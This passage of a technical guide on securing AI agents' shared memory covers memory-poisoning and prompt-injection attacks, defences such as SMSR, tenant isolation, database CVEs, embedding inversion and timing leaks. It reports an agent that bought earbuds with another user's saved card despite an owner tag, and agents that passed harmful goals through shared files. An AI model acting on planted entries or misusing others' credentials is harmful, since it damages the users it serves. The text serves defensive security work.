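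**Removing near-duplicates** merges entries that are very similar to each other. If the three copies become one, the employee's note moves up to second place. But an attacker can vary the wording. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so in principle hundreds of entries could all score 0.96 with the query but only 0.96² = 0.92 with each other. To merge those, the company would have to set the limit for duplicates at about 0.92 or lower. The employee's note has a similarity of 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.936 with the stranger's entry, so the software would treat those two as duplicates as well and, if it keeps the higher-ranked one, discard the correct address. The reviewer should therefore ask which entry in a group the software keeps. Corrections are at particular risk because they often repeat most of the entry they correct.

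**A limit per source** allows, for example, one result from each ticket or account. It handles repeated tickets well if the system records their origin, but an attacker with several accounts can get around it. It can also leave out necessary facts when a customer's tickets are the only source of several of them, such as a gate code, a narrow staircase and a preferred day. Reserving one of the three places for notes by employees would work better here. The model would then receive the workshop address however many tickets the stranger sends, as long as the note containing it is the best match among the employees' notes.

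**Ranking by provenance** lowers the scores of less trusted sources. In the example, the penalty for tickets must exceed 0.16 for the employee's note to rank first. Every legitimate ticket must then outscore a trusted note by the same margin to rank above it, and facts that only customers know may never appear. In Karunanidhi's tests, a strong penalty also excluded correct entries.

Srivastava and He suggest subtracting a risk score for the entry's content instead:

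score = α × similarity − β × risk

Here α and β are weights. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score of a planted record about skipping validation, with a risk of 0.6, would drop from 0.96 to 0.66. The idea was not tested. A planted record with a false address would probably keep its score of 0.96, because nothing about it looks risky, while a genuine record of an unusual but permitted procedure could rank lower.

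**Age decay** lowers the scores of old entries. This often favours the attacker at first, since a planted entry may be newer than the fact it replaces. If scores halve every two years, the employee's note falls to 0.40 while last week's false address stays near 0.96. Wang and colleagues tested forgetting during later harmless conversation. Between 10 and 40 rounds, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 90%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell further, from 94% to 86%. Decay suits temporary facts, such as a holiday absence, but allergies and permanent addresses need to be exempt.

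**Agreement among entries** selects the answer that most results support. It helps when several independent honest entries cover the same fact, but fails when the attacker's entries fill most of the results. A fact recorded only once always loses to two planted entries. Counting sources instead of entries makes the attack harder, but an attacker with two false accounts can still outvote the one employee who recorded the fact.

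Another form of agreement check compares the model's answers with and without memory. Sharma tested a version of A-MemGuard, a defence of this type, that discards the memory-based answer when the two differ. Only 3.8% of attacks succeeded. The questions concerned the internal rules of an invented company, which the model could not know without memory, so the false answers always differed from the answers given without it. An answer based on a true but private fact, such as a customer's workshop address, would also differ, and the defence would probably reject it. Sharma gives no accuracy figure for this defence on clean questions.

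### What SMSR proves

Sharma's own defence, Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval (SMSR), combines signatures with random sampling. The June 2026 paper gives a mathematical bound on how often an attack can succeed.

When the agent saves an entry, a server computes a code from the text, the session, the time and a secret key. The search ignores entries without a valid code, so an intruder who can add rows to the database but lacks the key can't get them into the results. In the tests, this reduced the success rate of such attacks from at least 93% to zero. However, the agent's own entries receive valid codes, including the false address it copied from a ticket.

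The second part deals with these signed entries:

1. The search retrieves m candidates, more than the model will read at once.
2. The system draws k of them at random and asks the model to answer from those.
3. It repeats the draw n times.
4. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

Within the candidates, rank no longer matters. An entry that scores 0.96 has the same chance of entering a draw as the one in twentieth place. If t of the m candidates are planted, the chance that a draw contains none is

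p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The proof assumes the worst, that every draw with a planted entry produces the attacker's answer. The attack then wins at most as often as planted entries turn up in a majority of draws:

bound = Σ C(n, i) × (1 − p)ⁱ × pⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from the smallest majority up to n

With one planted entry among 20 candidates and k = 5, the chance that a draw omits the entry is p = 15/20 = 0.75, so a quarter of the draws contain it. The chance that at least three of five draws contain it is 10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵, or 10.4%.

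| Candidates | Planted | Bound | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 40.2% | Not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 68.4% | Not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The measurements used Claude Haiku 4.5, with 450 trials per row. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gave 8.0% in the first setting. In a more realistic test, an attacker used ordinary chat to get the agent to save the false content, and SMSR cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

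The bound depends on t, the number of planted entries among the candidates, and SMSR doesn't itself limit t. Sharma suggests write quotas and duplicate detection to limit it but did not test them. A stranger who sends twenty tickets could fill the pool, and the proof would then guarantee nothing. The proof also doesn't cover cases where someone steals the key or where clean draws produce the attacker's answer anyway.

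The proof and the algorithm also differ because the proof counts strict majorities, while the algorithm picks the most common of three labels. With seven draws, three malicious answers would beat two correct ones and two that are neither, although three is not a majority. Anyone who builds the system should require a strict majority. The judge is another problem. The tests defined a correct and a malicious answer for each question, but a live service has no such list, so it would have to group answers by meaning without knowing which group is right.

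Like Louck, Sharma argues that a filter can't guarantee protection by checking content alone. But a filter that rejects everything would guarantee protection, so the proof needs the unstated condition that the filter admits ordinary text on the subject.

SMSR often leaves out legitimate entries that exist only once. The employee's note has the same chance as a lone planted entry, so it appears in most of the five draws only 10.4% of the time. The rest of the time, the model has to answer without the workshop address in most draws. Keeping the bound near 10% against three planted entries requires 57 candidates, which lowers the note's chance of appearing in most draws to about 0.6%. Changing the key does even more harm, because it invalidates every earlier entry unless the company signs the old ones again. Sharma recommends changing it every 30 to 90 days.

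The paper reports a small loss of accuracy on clean questions, from 90% to 85%. There were 80 such trials across four configurations, so if each configuration had 20, the difference is a single question. The paper gives no separate result for facts recorded only once. Each query also needs ten model calls instead of one, which a company might accept for a large refund but probably not for every delivery question.

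## Keeping one user's memories from another

The ranking controls deal with false entries, but a true entry can also do harm if the search shows it to the wrong person. The support agent's searches cover all three organisations, so an employee of the furniture retailer who asks how to handle an angry customer may receive a note about a customer of the shoe shop, including her name and address.

*Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often a memory search returns another user's login details. The study pooled 763 past logins of 99 simulated users in one store and searched it for notes relevant to 414 tasks. When each search returned five notes, another user's credential came back for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. Across 54 combinations of note style, query, search method and number of notes returned, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%.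 Only dividing the store by user removed the exposure.

### The rule for a safe search

A safe search returns an entry only if it is relevant to the query and the caller may read it. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the rule for a collection D, a user u, a query q and a document d:

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here θ is a minimum relevance score, and P is a policy that returns permit or deny. P depends on who is asking and who owns the entry, and an embedding contains neither fact.

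In May 2026 Arceo and Narsing tested the rule on three synthetic tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and some overlap in topics. They ran 300 probes in which a user from one tenant asked for another's documents. A probe counted as a leak if the search returned at least one forbidden chunk (a piece of a document that the database stores separately). Unfiltered search leaked in 98–100% of probes, and filtered search leaked in none.

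The probes asked for forbidden material, so the unfiltered figure is unsurprising. The filtered result is more useful, particularly because it also held against prompt injection. Using GPT-4o-mini as the model, Arceo and Narsing sent 90 probes that tried to override instructions or impersonate someone with more rights. Without the filter, 62% to 80% retrieved another tenant's data, but none did with it, because the forbidden text never reached the model.

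### Why the check belongs on the server

The experiment also tested running the agent's loop of model calls and tool calls either on the server or on the client (the program on the user's side). Filtered search leaked nothing in either setup. But the client setup was safe only because the test client called the filtered search as intended. A modified client could call an unfiltered search instead, and the leaks would return.

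When the search runs on the server, the client can choose the question but not the filter. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, 14 of them for contacting the login system. Running the whole loop on the server added roughly three seconds per answer. A company can avoid most of that delay by leaving parts of the loop on the client, as long as the server refuses every unfiltered search.

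Arceo and Narsing tested their own framework, OGX, and derived their figure of zero from four assumptions. The operators of a real service must establish that each assumption holds for their system.

| Assumption | What the experiment shows about it | What to test on the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| The login system assigns every access token to the right tenant | Little, because a simple mock assigned the tokens | The account of an employee who moved from the shoe shop to the furniture retailer, and expired tokens |
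| The owner of an entry is set when it is stored and can't change | The owners stayed fixed during the test | Attempts to change the owner through an update, an import or the nightly merge |
| The model may reveal anything in its context, so the check comes first | No leaks, even under prompt injection | The full context of a request, including history and tool outputs, for other tenants' text |
| The database correctly applies any filter it receives | Nothing, because the test database could not filter during a search | A harmless marker entry for each tenant, and searches for it from the other two |

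The guarantee also excludes intruders who control the server, insiders with access to the infrastructure, and leaks through timing or caches.

### Identity from the session

The server should take the caller's identity from the authenticated session, which records who logged in. If the search tool lets the model fill in the tenant, malicious instructions in a ticket can cause the model to enter a different one. The tool should accept only the query, and the server should add the tenant. A reviewer can find this problem by checking the tool definitions for every field that names a user, account, conversation or collection.

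The memory system Mem0 exposed users' memories because it did not tie the user identifier to a login. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59705* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a component called openmemory/api that did not require callers to log in. Anyone who could reach it could supply any user's identifier and read, write or delete that user's memories. They could also pause memory for everyone with one command. Two months earlier, in May 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31241* (2026) had described a similar flaw in the deletion function of the Mem0 1.0.0 server.

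Some requests have no logged-in user. When a ticket arrives, the session belongs to the furniture retailer's ticket queue, and the name in the ticket is unverified. The agent should therefore not disclose a customer's notes to the sender until the sender has proved that they are that customer. The nightly job also has no user, so it should run once for each organisation, with access only to that organisation's entries.

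### The same rule for every operation

Users and programs can also list, update, delete, restore and export entries, and each operation needs the same check as the search. Open WebUI, an AI platform that companies run on their own servers, closed gaps of this kind in at least four versions.

NVD's *CVE-2026-44570 Detail*, from the US government's database of software flaws, reports that in the earliest of these versions, an ordinary user could search and delete other people's memories. The update function blocked changes to another user's entry but returned the entry's text. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2765* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a separate search function that checked only whether the caller had logged in. It accepted any collection name, and memory collections had predictable names.

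A later ownership check recognised collections of memories and uploaded files by the start of their names and allowed access to all other collections. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44557* and *CVE-2026-45398* describe the consequences for knowledge bases, the platform's document collections.

| Fixed in version | What any logged-in user could do before the fix |
|---|---|
| 0.6.19 | View, delete and restore other users' memories |
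| 0.8.6 | Read other users' memories and files through a second search function |
| 0.9.0 | Obtain a list of every knowledge base on the server |
| 0.9.5 | Read or overwrite a private knowledge base by supplying its identifier |

The check protected only what it listed and permitted everything else. It is safer to deny access unless a rule allows it, and to send every operation through the same code. OSV rates the flaw in the second search function as low severity, 3.1 out of 10. A service with several organisations should take it more seriously, because an attacker needs only an ordinary account, which every tenant has.

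Merging needs particular care because it involves two entries. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, checks the owner of both before it changes either. Its approve, reject and merge functions look for an entry with the right identifier, owner and status, and return the same error whichever of these is wrong, so a caller can't use the errors to find out which identifiers exist. But everyone who operates its review page shares one access key, so the software can't distinguish one organisation's reviewer from another's.

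A reviewer can check all this with four identifiers: one for the caller's own entry, one for an entry in a colleague's private notes, one for another tenant's entry, and one that matches no entry. Every operation should succeed on the first and return the same refusal for the other three.

### Ownership set at writing

The server should record the owner when it saves an entry, using the session that caused the write. It shouldn't ask the model who the owner is. An old entry without an owner should stay hidden until someone establishes whose it is. If the agent derives an entry from several others, only people who may read all of the originals should be able to read the result:

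readers(new entry) = readers(e₁) ∩ readers(e₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(eₙ)

Nobody would be allowed to read a summary that combines private notes from the shoe shop and the furniture retailer, so the nightly job should not create one.

The owner's name can also appear in the entry's text, where the model sees it. A study by So and colleagues tested how much this helps once another user's credential has reached the context. They replaced the user's login for one app in memory with someone else's valid login. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, then attempted 35 tasks each.

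| How the text presents the other user's login | Runs that used it, out of 35 (lowest and highest model) |
|---|---|
| As the user's own record, with no owner named | 28 to 33 |
| The same, with the owner's name in a tag at the end | 0 to 28 |
| The same, with the tag and a warning | 0 to 23 |
| As a note from an earlier session, with no owner named | 0 to 20 |
| As a note from an earlier session, with the owner named in the sentence | 0 or 1 |

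In the first arrangement, the other person's account changed in 4 to 15 of the 35 runs, depending on the model. In one case DeepSeek 4.1 Flash ignored an owner tag, bought earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine tests of whether it had completed the task. A reviewer who checks only task completion would miss such a purchase.

The test was deliberately severe. With realistic searches over the shared store, the agents rarely used another person's login, and they almost never did when the user's own login was also present. The test still isolates the effect of the name well, because the runs in each of the 305 pairs differed only in whether the notes named the owner. Naming the owner cut misuse from 92 runs to 1. Notes that named the wrong owner brought back much of the misuse, so the name has to come from an authenticated source.

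The researchers rightly treat naming the owner as a second layer of protection behind access control. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), a September study of agents that share memories, found that labels often don't keep users' preferences separate. Its system reserved seven of ten search results for the current user's preferences. An audit of failed tasks still found agents applying other users' preferences, despite source labels and instructions not to. The study concludes that an agent should retrieve preferences only from the current user's own store.

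### Separate stores, namespaces and filters

A company can keep tenants apart in three main ways. It can give each tenant its own database, give each one a namespace (a named partition that a search has to specify) in a shared database, or keep all entries in one index and filter every query by owner.

| Layout | What a single mistake can expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | One tenant's entries, if a password or address leads to the wrong database | More systems to run and update |
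| Separate namespaces | One tenant's entries, if a search names the wrong partition | Limits on the number of partitions, and harder searches across them |
| Shared index with a filter | Every tenant's entries, if a query has no filter or a faulty one | Careful checks on every query |

Flaws in Spring AI, a Java library for building AI applications, show how a filter can fail even when it is in place. Some of the library's components copied user-supplied text into the filter, so a crafted value could change the filter's logic. In March, Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) described one such flaw, which let logged-in users read documents that the filter should have hidden. Versions 1.0.4 and 1.1.3 fixed it. In April, Spring's *VectorStoreChatMemoryAdvisor conversation scoping can lead to cross-tenant memory exfiltration* (2026) reported another flaw, in chat memory, which could reveal other users'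 conversations if an application accepted the conversation's identifier from the user. The March fix did not correct this flaw, which required version 1.0.6 or 1.1.5.

Tenable's *Spring AI SQL Injection in PgVectorStore and friends* reports a related problem in the library's connections to three databases. An attacker could bypass the separation between tenants and delete rows. Even filters that developers made with the library's own builder were vulnerable. The usual remedy is to send values to the database separately from the command.

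Separate databases avoid this kind of failure, but tenants may still share other parts of the service. In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each department its own store and model instance, using gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-7B. Their defences succeeded in 92% of tests, which included attacks on the infrastructure, and they attribute the remaining risk to badly configured credentials and shared logs. They estimate that hardware for a separate large model costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars per instance. That expense is hard to justify for memory alone. A shared model is acceptable if the server builds each context only from permitted entries, although this restriction doesn't protect anything the model has learned from a tenant's data in training.

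Because the support agent serves only three organisations, each should have its own database, or at least its own namespace. Inside each one, a filter can separate customers and employees. A mistake in the filter could then expose the furniture retailer's notes to its own staff without affecting the other two organisations.

### Filtering before or after the search

When a search returns only the top k entries, it matters whether it filters by permission before or after ranking. A search that filters first ranks only the caller's entries and returns the best k. One that filters afterwards ranks everyone's entries, takes the top k and discards those the caller may not read. It reveals no forbidden text, but it may have few or no entries left to return. If the search used only a minimum score instead of top-k, the order would not matter, because an entry that passes both the score and permission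 checks would appear either way.

Over-fetching means retrieving extra candidates to make up for the discarded ones. Arceo and Narsing tested fivefold over-fetching, which retrieves 25 candidates for a search that should return five. They measured recall at 5, the share of the five correct results that the search finds.

The paper doesn't state how many chunks the caller owned, but an example with 20 reproduces its figures. If the index holds N chunks in total and the other tenants' chunks match the query as well as the caller's do, then on average 25 × 20 / N of the candidates belong to the caller. The search should find five results, so the expected recall is 100 / N.

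| Chunks in the index (N) | Caller's chunks among the 25 candidates | Expected recall at 5 | Recall in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The caller's entries haven't changed, but other tenants' chunks now take up nearly all the places among the candidates. To get five of the caller's 20 chunks from an index of 50,000, the search would have to fetch about 12,500 candidates. The decline would be slower if the tenants wrote about different subjects, but all three of the support agent's organisations write about refunds, complaints and late deliveries, so their notes are more likely to match the same searches.

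This failure is easy to miss because the search produces no error. The agent finds no note about the customer's workshop and sends the wardrobe door to her home. The problem is worst for the tenant with the fewest entries, and another tenant can aggravate it by adding many entries of its own, without seeing the notes they displace.

Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that filter during the search, such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus, and report that recall then stays at 1.000 at every size. A reviewer should still measure recall on the actual service, because many databases speed up searches with an approximate index, which examines only part of the collection, and some apply the filter only after the index has returned its candidates. OGX also checks the results after the search, whichever database it uses. This second check is worth copying because it can stop a leak when the database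 fails to apply a filter.

### Copies outside the memory store

Caches, summaries, logs and conversation histories can hold the same text as the memory store, so the rule has to cover them too. Some services save answers and reuse them for similar questions. If such a cache doesn't separate tenants, the shoe shop's employee can receive an answer the agent wrote from the furniture retailer's notes. A search filter can't prevent this because no search takes place. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a security review of a common standard for connecting agents to tools, suggests turning off cache sharing between users.

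An open conversation can still contain the text of notes that an employee no longer has permission to see. Arceo and Narsing recommend storing conversation history separately for each tenant and checking permissions again at every turn. If the agent has summarized the conversation, the server also needs a record of which entries went into the summary.

Even correct permission checks can fail if the software beneath them mixes up responses. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (tianpan.co blog, 2026) describes a 2023 ChatGPT incident in which a cancelled request left data in a reusable connection, and the next request on that connection received the previous user's response. Names, billing addresses and the last four digits of credit cards leaked over nine hours. A reviewer can test for similar faults by sending many simultaneous requests from two test tenants, cancelling some, and checking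 every response for the other tenant's marker entries.

Some memory systems store entries as a graph, in which a note about an order might link to notes about the customer and the supplier. A search may start at a permitted entry and follow a link to a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a system called Retrieval Pivot that checks permission at every link. Shared files also need attention. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports that when Das and colleagues (2026) turned off the memory functions of agents with harmful goals, some of the agents passed those goals on through shared files instead.

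### When users share memory on purpose

Access control prevents people from reading entries they shouldn't, but it doesn't protect employees from a false entry they are all supposed to read. If the furniture retailer gives its staff a shared memory, the temporary worker can plant a false entry in it, for instance with MINJA, and every colleague who retrieves that entry has permission to do so.

Memories saved without malicious intent can cause similar errors. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in April with GPT-4o in *No Attacker Needed*. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to search a hospital database for patients from "last year" and explains that she means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. When another user asks about last year and means the calendar year, the agent applies the first user's definition and returns a wrong number without warning.

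Such entries changed 57% to 71% of later results across three datasets, which shows that permission to read an entry doesn't reliably indicate whether it applies. The researchers designed the conventions by hand and paired them with related tasks that the agent could otherwise solve, so the figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in normal use.

The researchers then had an LLM rewrite each exchange to remove personal definitions and preferences before saving it. If the LLM could not separate these from the useful content, the system saved nothing. On the Slack dataset, where the shared memory consisted of conversations, the share of changed results fell from 57% to 6%. On one of the hospital datasets, it fell only from 71% to 33%. The hospital agent also saves program code, and a convention such as rounding costs to whole numbers can remain in the code after the LLM removes it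 from the text. Saved code and procedures therefore need their own review before anyone shares them.

### Promoting a private entry to shared memory

A service can start with private entries and copy selected ones into a shared store. The following rules suit the furniture retailer and would need adjusting for other organisations:

1. **Entries stay private unless someone proposes them.** The agent may suggest an entry, but it can't move one on its own.
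2. **Someone other than the author approves it.** That person should be responsible for the subject, such as the head of deliveries for a note about couriers.
3. **The approver sees the exact text and its source.** Any later edit needs a new approval.
4. **The entry states when it applies.** "For the monthly sales report, last year means the past 12 months" is safe to share in a way that the bare definition is not.
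5. **Some content always stays private.** This includes passwords, customers' details and personal preferences. Payment rules belong in the payment software.
6. **The entry goes to the smallest group that needs it.** A note for the delivery team doesn't have to reach the whole company, and nothing crosses from one organisation to another.
7. **Permission to read doesn't include permission to write.** Most employees need only to read the shared store.
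8. **The server keeps a record of the author, the approver and every copy.** Without it, nobody can withdraw the entry reliably.

Suppose a warehouse employee learns that a courier no longer accepts parcels above 30 kilograms. The agent saves this to her private memory, and she proposes sharing it with the delivery team. The head of deliveries checks the limit with the courier, adds the courier's name and an expiry date, and approves the entry. If a temporary worker proposed a false limit, the same check would expose it. The rules depend on this check, because a manager who approved a false entry without it would give the entry more authority than it had in the worker's private notes.

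## Securing the database and the embeddings

Permission filters and ranking controls work only if every request passes through the software that applies them. The support agent's database also accepts direct network connections. Someone who connects this way bypasses the application's filter and can search without naming a tenant or overwrite a customer's delivery address. Giving each of the three organisations its own database helps little if all three databases run on one server and an intruder gains administrative rights over it.

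### Two authentication failures in Milvus

Milvus is an open-source vector database, which stores embeddings and finds those nearest to a query. Clients normally reach it through a proxy, which checks their login. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64513* (2025) describes a flaw that let anyone who could reach the proxy skip this check and read, change or delete all the data. It rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. Wiz's *CVE-2025-64513*, a security vendor's analysis, traces the flaw to a request header called sourceID, which the proxy wrongly trusted. Senders write their own request headers, so a header alone cannot prove who sent a request. Companies that could not upgrade immediately could remove this header from all incoming requests at their gateway.

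The second flaw was simpler to exploit. Milvus also opens port 9091 by default, for metrics and management. NVD's *CVE-2026-26190 Detail*, published in February 2026, reports that the full programming interface was available on this port without a login. According to Corgea's *Milvus*, a vendor's copy of the security advisory, this was true even when the administrator had turned on authentication for the main ports. A reviewer who tested only a main port would have been refused access and wrongly concluded that the database was protected.

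A debugging function on the same port did require a token, but Milvus derived the token from a setting whose default value was well known. An outsider with the token could read storage keys and password hashes, stop the proxy and write files to the server. Changing the setting protected only the debugging function. *CVE-2026-26190*, from Croatia's national computer emergency team (CERT.hr), gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8.

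| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | What someone without a login could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64513 | Before 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5 | 2.4.24, 2.5.21, 2.6.5 | Take full control through the proxy |
| CVE-2026-26190 | Before 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 | 2.5.27, 2.6.10 | Use the whole interface through port 9091 |
| CVE-2026-69111 | Up to 2.6.22, and 3.0.0 | Unclear | Shut down parts of the database through port 9091 |

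Version 2.6.5 fixed the first flaw but not the second, which remained until 2.6.10. NVD lists no fixed release in the 2.4 series, so a server on 2.4.24 needs to move to a newer series.

The third flaw, from August 2026, shows that port 9091 was still unsafe to expose after the February fix. The description in OSV's *CVE-2026-69111* (2026) lists version 2.6.22 as affected, but a field extracted automatically from that description lists it as the fix. A vulnerability scanner that reads only that field would miss the flaw on a server running 2.6.22.

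### Checks on any memory database

The Milvus cases suggest the following checks, which apply to other databases too:

- **Listening ports.** List the open ports on the running server, since the manual may omit some, and send each one a harmless read request without a login.
- **Default tokens.** Look for passwords, tokens and keys that still have their installation values, including those of debugging functions.
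- **Service credentials.** The agent's account needs to read and write entries, but not to create users or delete collections. Each organisation should have its own account.
- **Network reach.** Try to connect from the internet, the office network and an unrelated program on the internal network. Only the agent's server should succeed. The agent's web tool needs the same test, because the August flaw requires only an ordinary web request, and a hostile ticket might get the agent to send one to an internal address.
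- **Patch level.** Compare the version that is actually running with the text of each advisory. After fixing a flaw like the February one, look for unfamiliar accounts and replace every password and key, because an upgrade doesn't remove an account that an intruder has created.
- **Backups.** A backup holds the same notes and embeddings as the database. Encrypt it with a key stored elsewhere, and make sure that the database's own credentials can't delete it.
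- **Logs.** The application's log won't show a connection that bypassed the application. The database should record access on every port and send the records to a system that its administrators can't alter. If the logs contain queries or notes, they need the same protection as the memory store.

### Reconstructing text from embeddings

An intruder who copies a memory database usually gets the text as well, because most systems store it beside the embedding. The embeddings need their own protection when a company encrypts the text but leaves the embeddings readable, or sends only embeddings to an outside search provider. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) warn in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that if a company keeps only embeddings to hold less personal data, someone may still be able to recover the text from them.

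Embedding inversion reconstructs a text from its embedding. The best-known method, vec2text, improves a guess step by step:

1. The attacker embeds millions of public texts with the victim's embedding model and trains a language model to turn embeddings back into text.
2. This model produces a first guess from a stolen embedding.
3. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding.
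4. A second trained model uses the difference to correct the guess.
5. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the similarity stops rising.

The attacker therefore needs the stolen embeddings and access to the embedding model that produced them, which for a commercial model means an ordinary account. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the training took Elaasar and Lopes about 62 hours on five graphics processors, and an attacker could reuse the result on every database that uses this model. Newer methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, a method from the same year that needs no training. An existing LLM proposes sentences, and the attacker scores them using queries to the victim's embedding model.

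Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text in 2023 and, in their best setting, recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. The table gives more recent results. F1 measures word overlap with the original, from 0 to 1.

| Study | Embedding model | Text length | Attacker's access | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaasar and Lopes | text-embedding-3-small | 60–80 characters | Embeddings and queries to the model | 47.4% of health questions and 14.4% of Wikipedia passages exactly |
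| Elaasar and Lopes | mistral-embed | 60–80 characters | The same | 31.6% and 9.9% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | GTR-base | 60–80 characters | The same | 14.8% and 9.0% |
| Wang, Cui and colleagues | GTR-base | Up to 32 tokens | The same | F1 of 0.87 |

The last row comes from *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), where it was the baseline for a test of added noise.

The newer exact-match rates are well below 92%, but they don't show that newer embedding models are safer. GTR-base was also among the models in the 2023 study, and Elaasar and Lopes, who warn against a direct comparison, used different texts and limited the search to at most five corrections. Their health texts were questions, not patient records, and standard openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to guess. The study also didn't separately measure how often names and numbers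 were recovered correctly. A reconstruction that gets only a house number wrong counts as a failure in these figures, although it still reveals a lot.

Agents' memory entries are often about as short as these test texts. For example, "The customer wants parcels delivered to her workshop, not her home." has 67 characters. Long texts are harder to recover. On news items averaging about 61 tokens, the attack in the last row reached an F1 of only 0.43, although the evaluation cut its outputs off at 32 tokens. But *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) recovered 47.4% of the words on whole pages from a type of index that stores many embeddings per page. The study used images of pages, so this rate doesn't carry over to short notes with one embedding each. Its attacker also picked the right embedding model out of 13 public ones in all 26,000 trials, so keeping the model's name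 secret is weak protection.

### Testing whether a text is stored

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular text is in a collection. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval-augmented generation, notes that retrieval can worsen this risk because some answers depend on a single stored record.

An attacker who has stolen the embeddings can easily test whether the database contains a suspected sentence, such as "The customer disputes her refund because of an illness". The attacker embeds the sentence and checks whether a stolen embedding is almost identical. The same test could help complete an inversion, which reconstructs text from its embedding. If the reconstruction gives the street but leaves the house number uncertain, the attacker can embed a version with each plausible number and keep the one closest to the stolen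 embedding.

### Leaks through scores, counts and response times

An outsider without a copy of the embeddings may learn similar things from the search itself. If the service withholds a note the outsider isn't allowed to read but still reports its similarity score, the outsider can search for a sentence they suspect is in the note, and a score close to 1 confirms the guess. Razeghi and Rahimi (2026) warn in *ScoreShield* that released scores can enable membership inference.

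The number of results can also reveal that hidden notes exist if the search filters by permission only after ranking. If an employee of the ticket agency has plenty of notes of her own but receives two results instead of five, she can infer that three hidden notes matched her question better than the next of her own notes. Filtering by permission before the search avoids this.

Filtering results after a search can also leak data through response times. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) attacked PostgreSQL, a widely used relational database, using a test table of one million invented patients. Each doctor could see only one clinic's patients. For some queries, PostgreSQL finds all matching rows before checking permission for each, so a query that matches a hidden patient takes slightly longer than one that matches nobody. The attacker,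 a doctor with permission to send queries, uses this difference to tell whether any number lies in a range, then halves the range and repeats the test. Recovering a nine-digit number takes about 30 correct answers.

Under one common type of access rule, one to four repetitions per query were enough for about 99.9% accuracy, even on a heavily loaded server. At that accuracy, all 30 answers are right about 97% of the time. Another type of rule gave a much noisier signal, and a single measurement on an idle server was 73% accurate. The researchers also recovered hidden words from Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two text search systems whose scores depend partly on documents the user isn't allowed to read.

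These tests didn't cover searches by embedding, but they matter for a memory store that keeps customer numbers or dates in ordinary database columns, or that combines semantic search with keyword search. The attacker has to control ranges or similar conditions in the query, so a search tool that accepts only a plain question gives the attacker much less opportunity than one that accepts database queries.

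A semantic cache, which reuses the answer to an earlier similar question, produces a larger timing difference. *Mirage* (2026) reports that cached answers arrived 70 to 450 milliseconds sooner than new ones in its tests. An attacker can send many versions of a question, each with a different name or diagnosis, and a fast answer suggests that someone has already asked about that name or diagnosis. The study's defence looks for such bursts and delays the answers. This cut the difference to 5 milliseconds or less without slowing the harmless test traffic. Separate caches for the three organisations would prevent one from probing another's questions, but colleagues within an organisation could still probe each other's.

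### Encryption and its limits

Disk encryption protects a stolen disk or backup if the thief doesn't have the key. It doesn't protect the data from someone who can query the running database, because the database decrypts the data to use it. Espiritu and Cash repeated their timing measurements with an encrypted disk and got essentially the same results.

Encrypting the embeddings is harder, because the server still has to compare them. One idea is to multiply them all by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling every embedding to the same length, because the multiplication doesn't change their directions.

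Some schemes scale and distort each embedding but roughly preserve which ones are close. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, tested such a scheme against an attacker who controls the server and sees only the identifiers of the returned records. Records that often come back together probably concern the same subject. The attack measures this for records j and l as

weight = |Qⱼ ∩ Qₗ| / |Qⱼ ∪ Qₗ|

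where Qⱼ is the set of queries that returned record j. If three queries returned at least one of two records and two of them returned both, the weight is 2/3.

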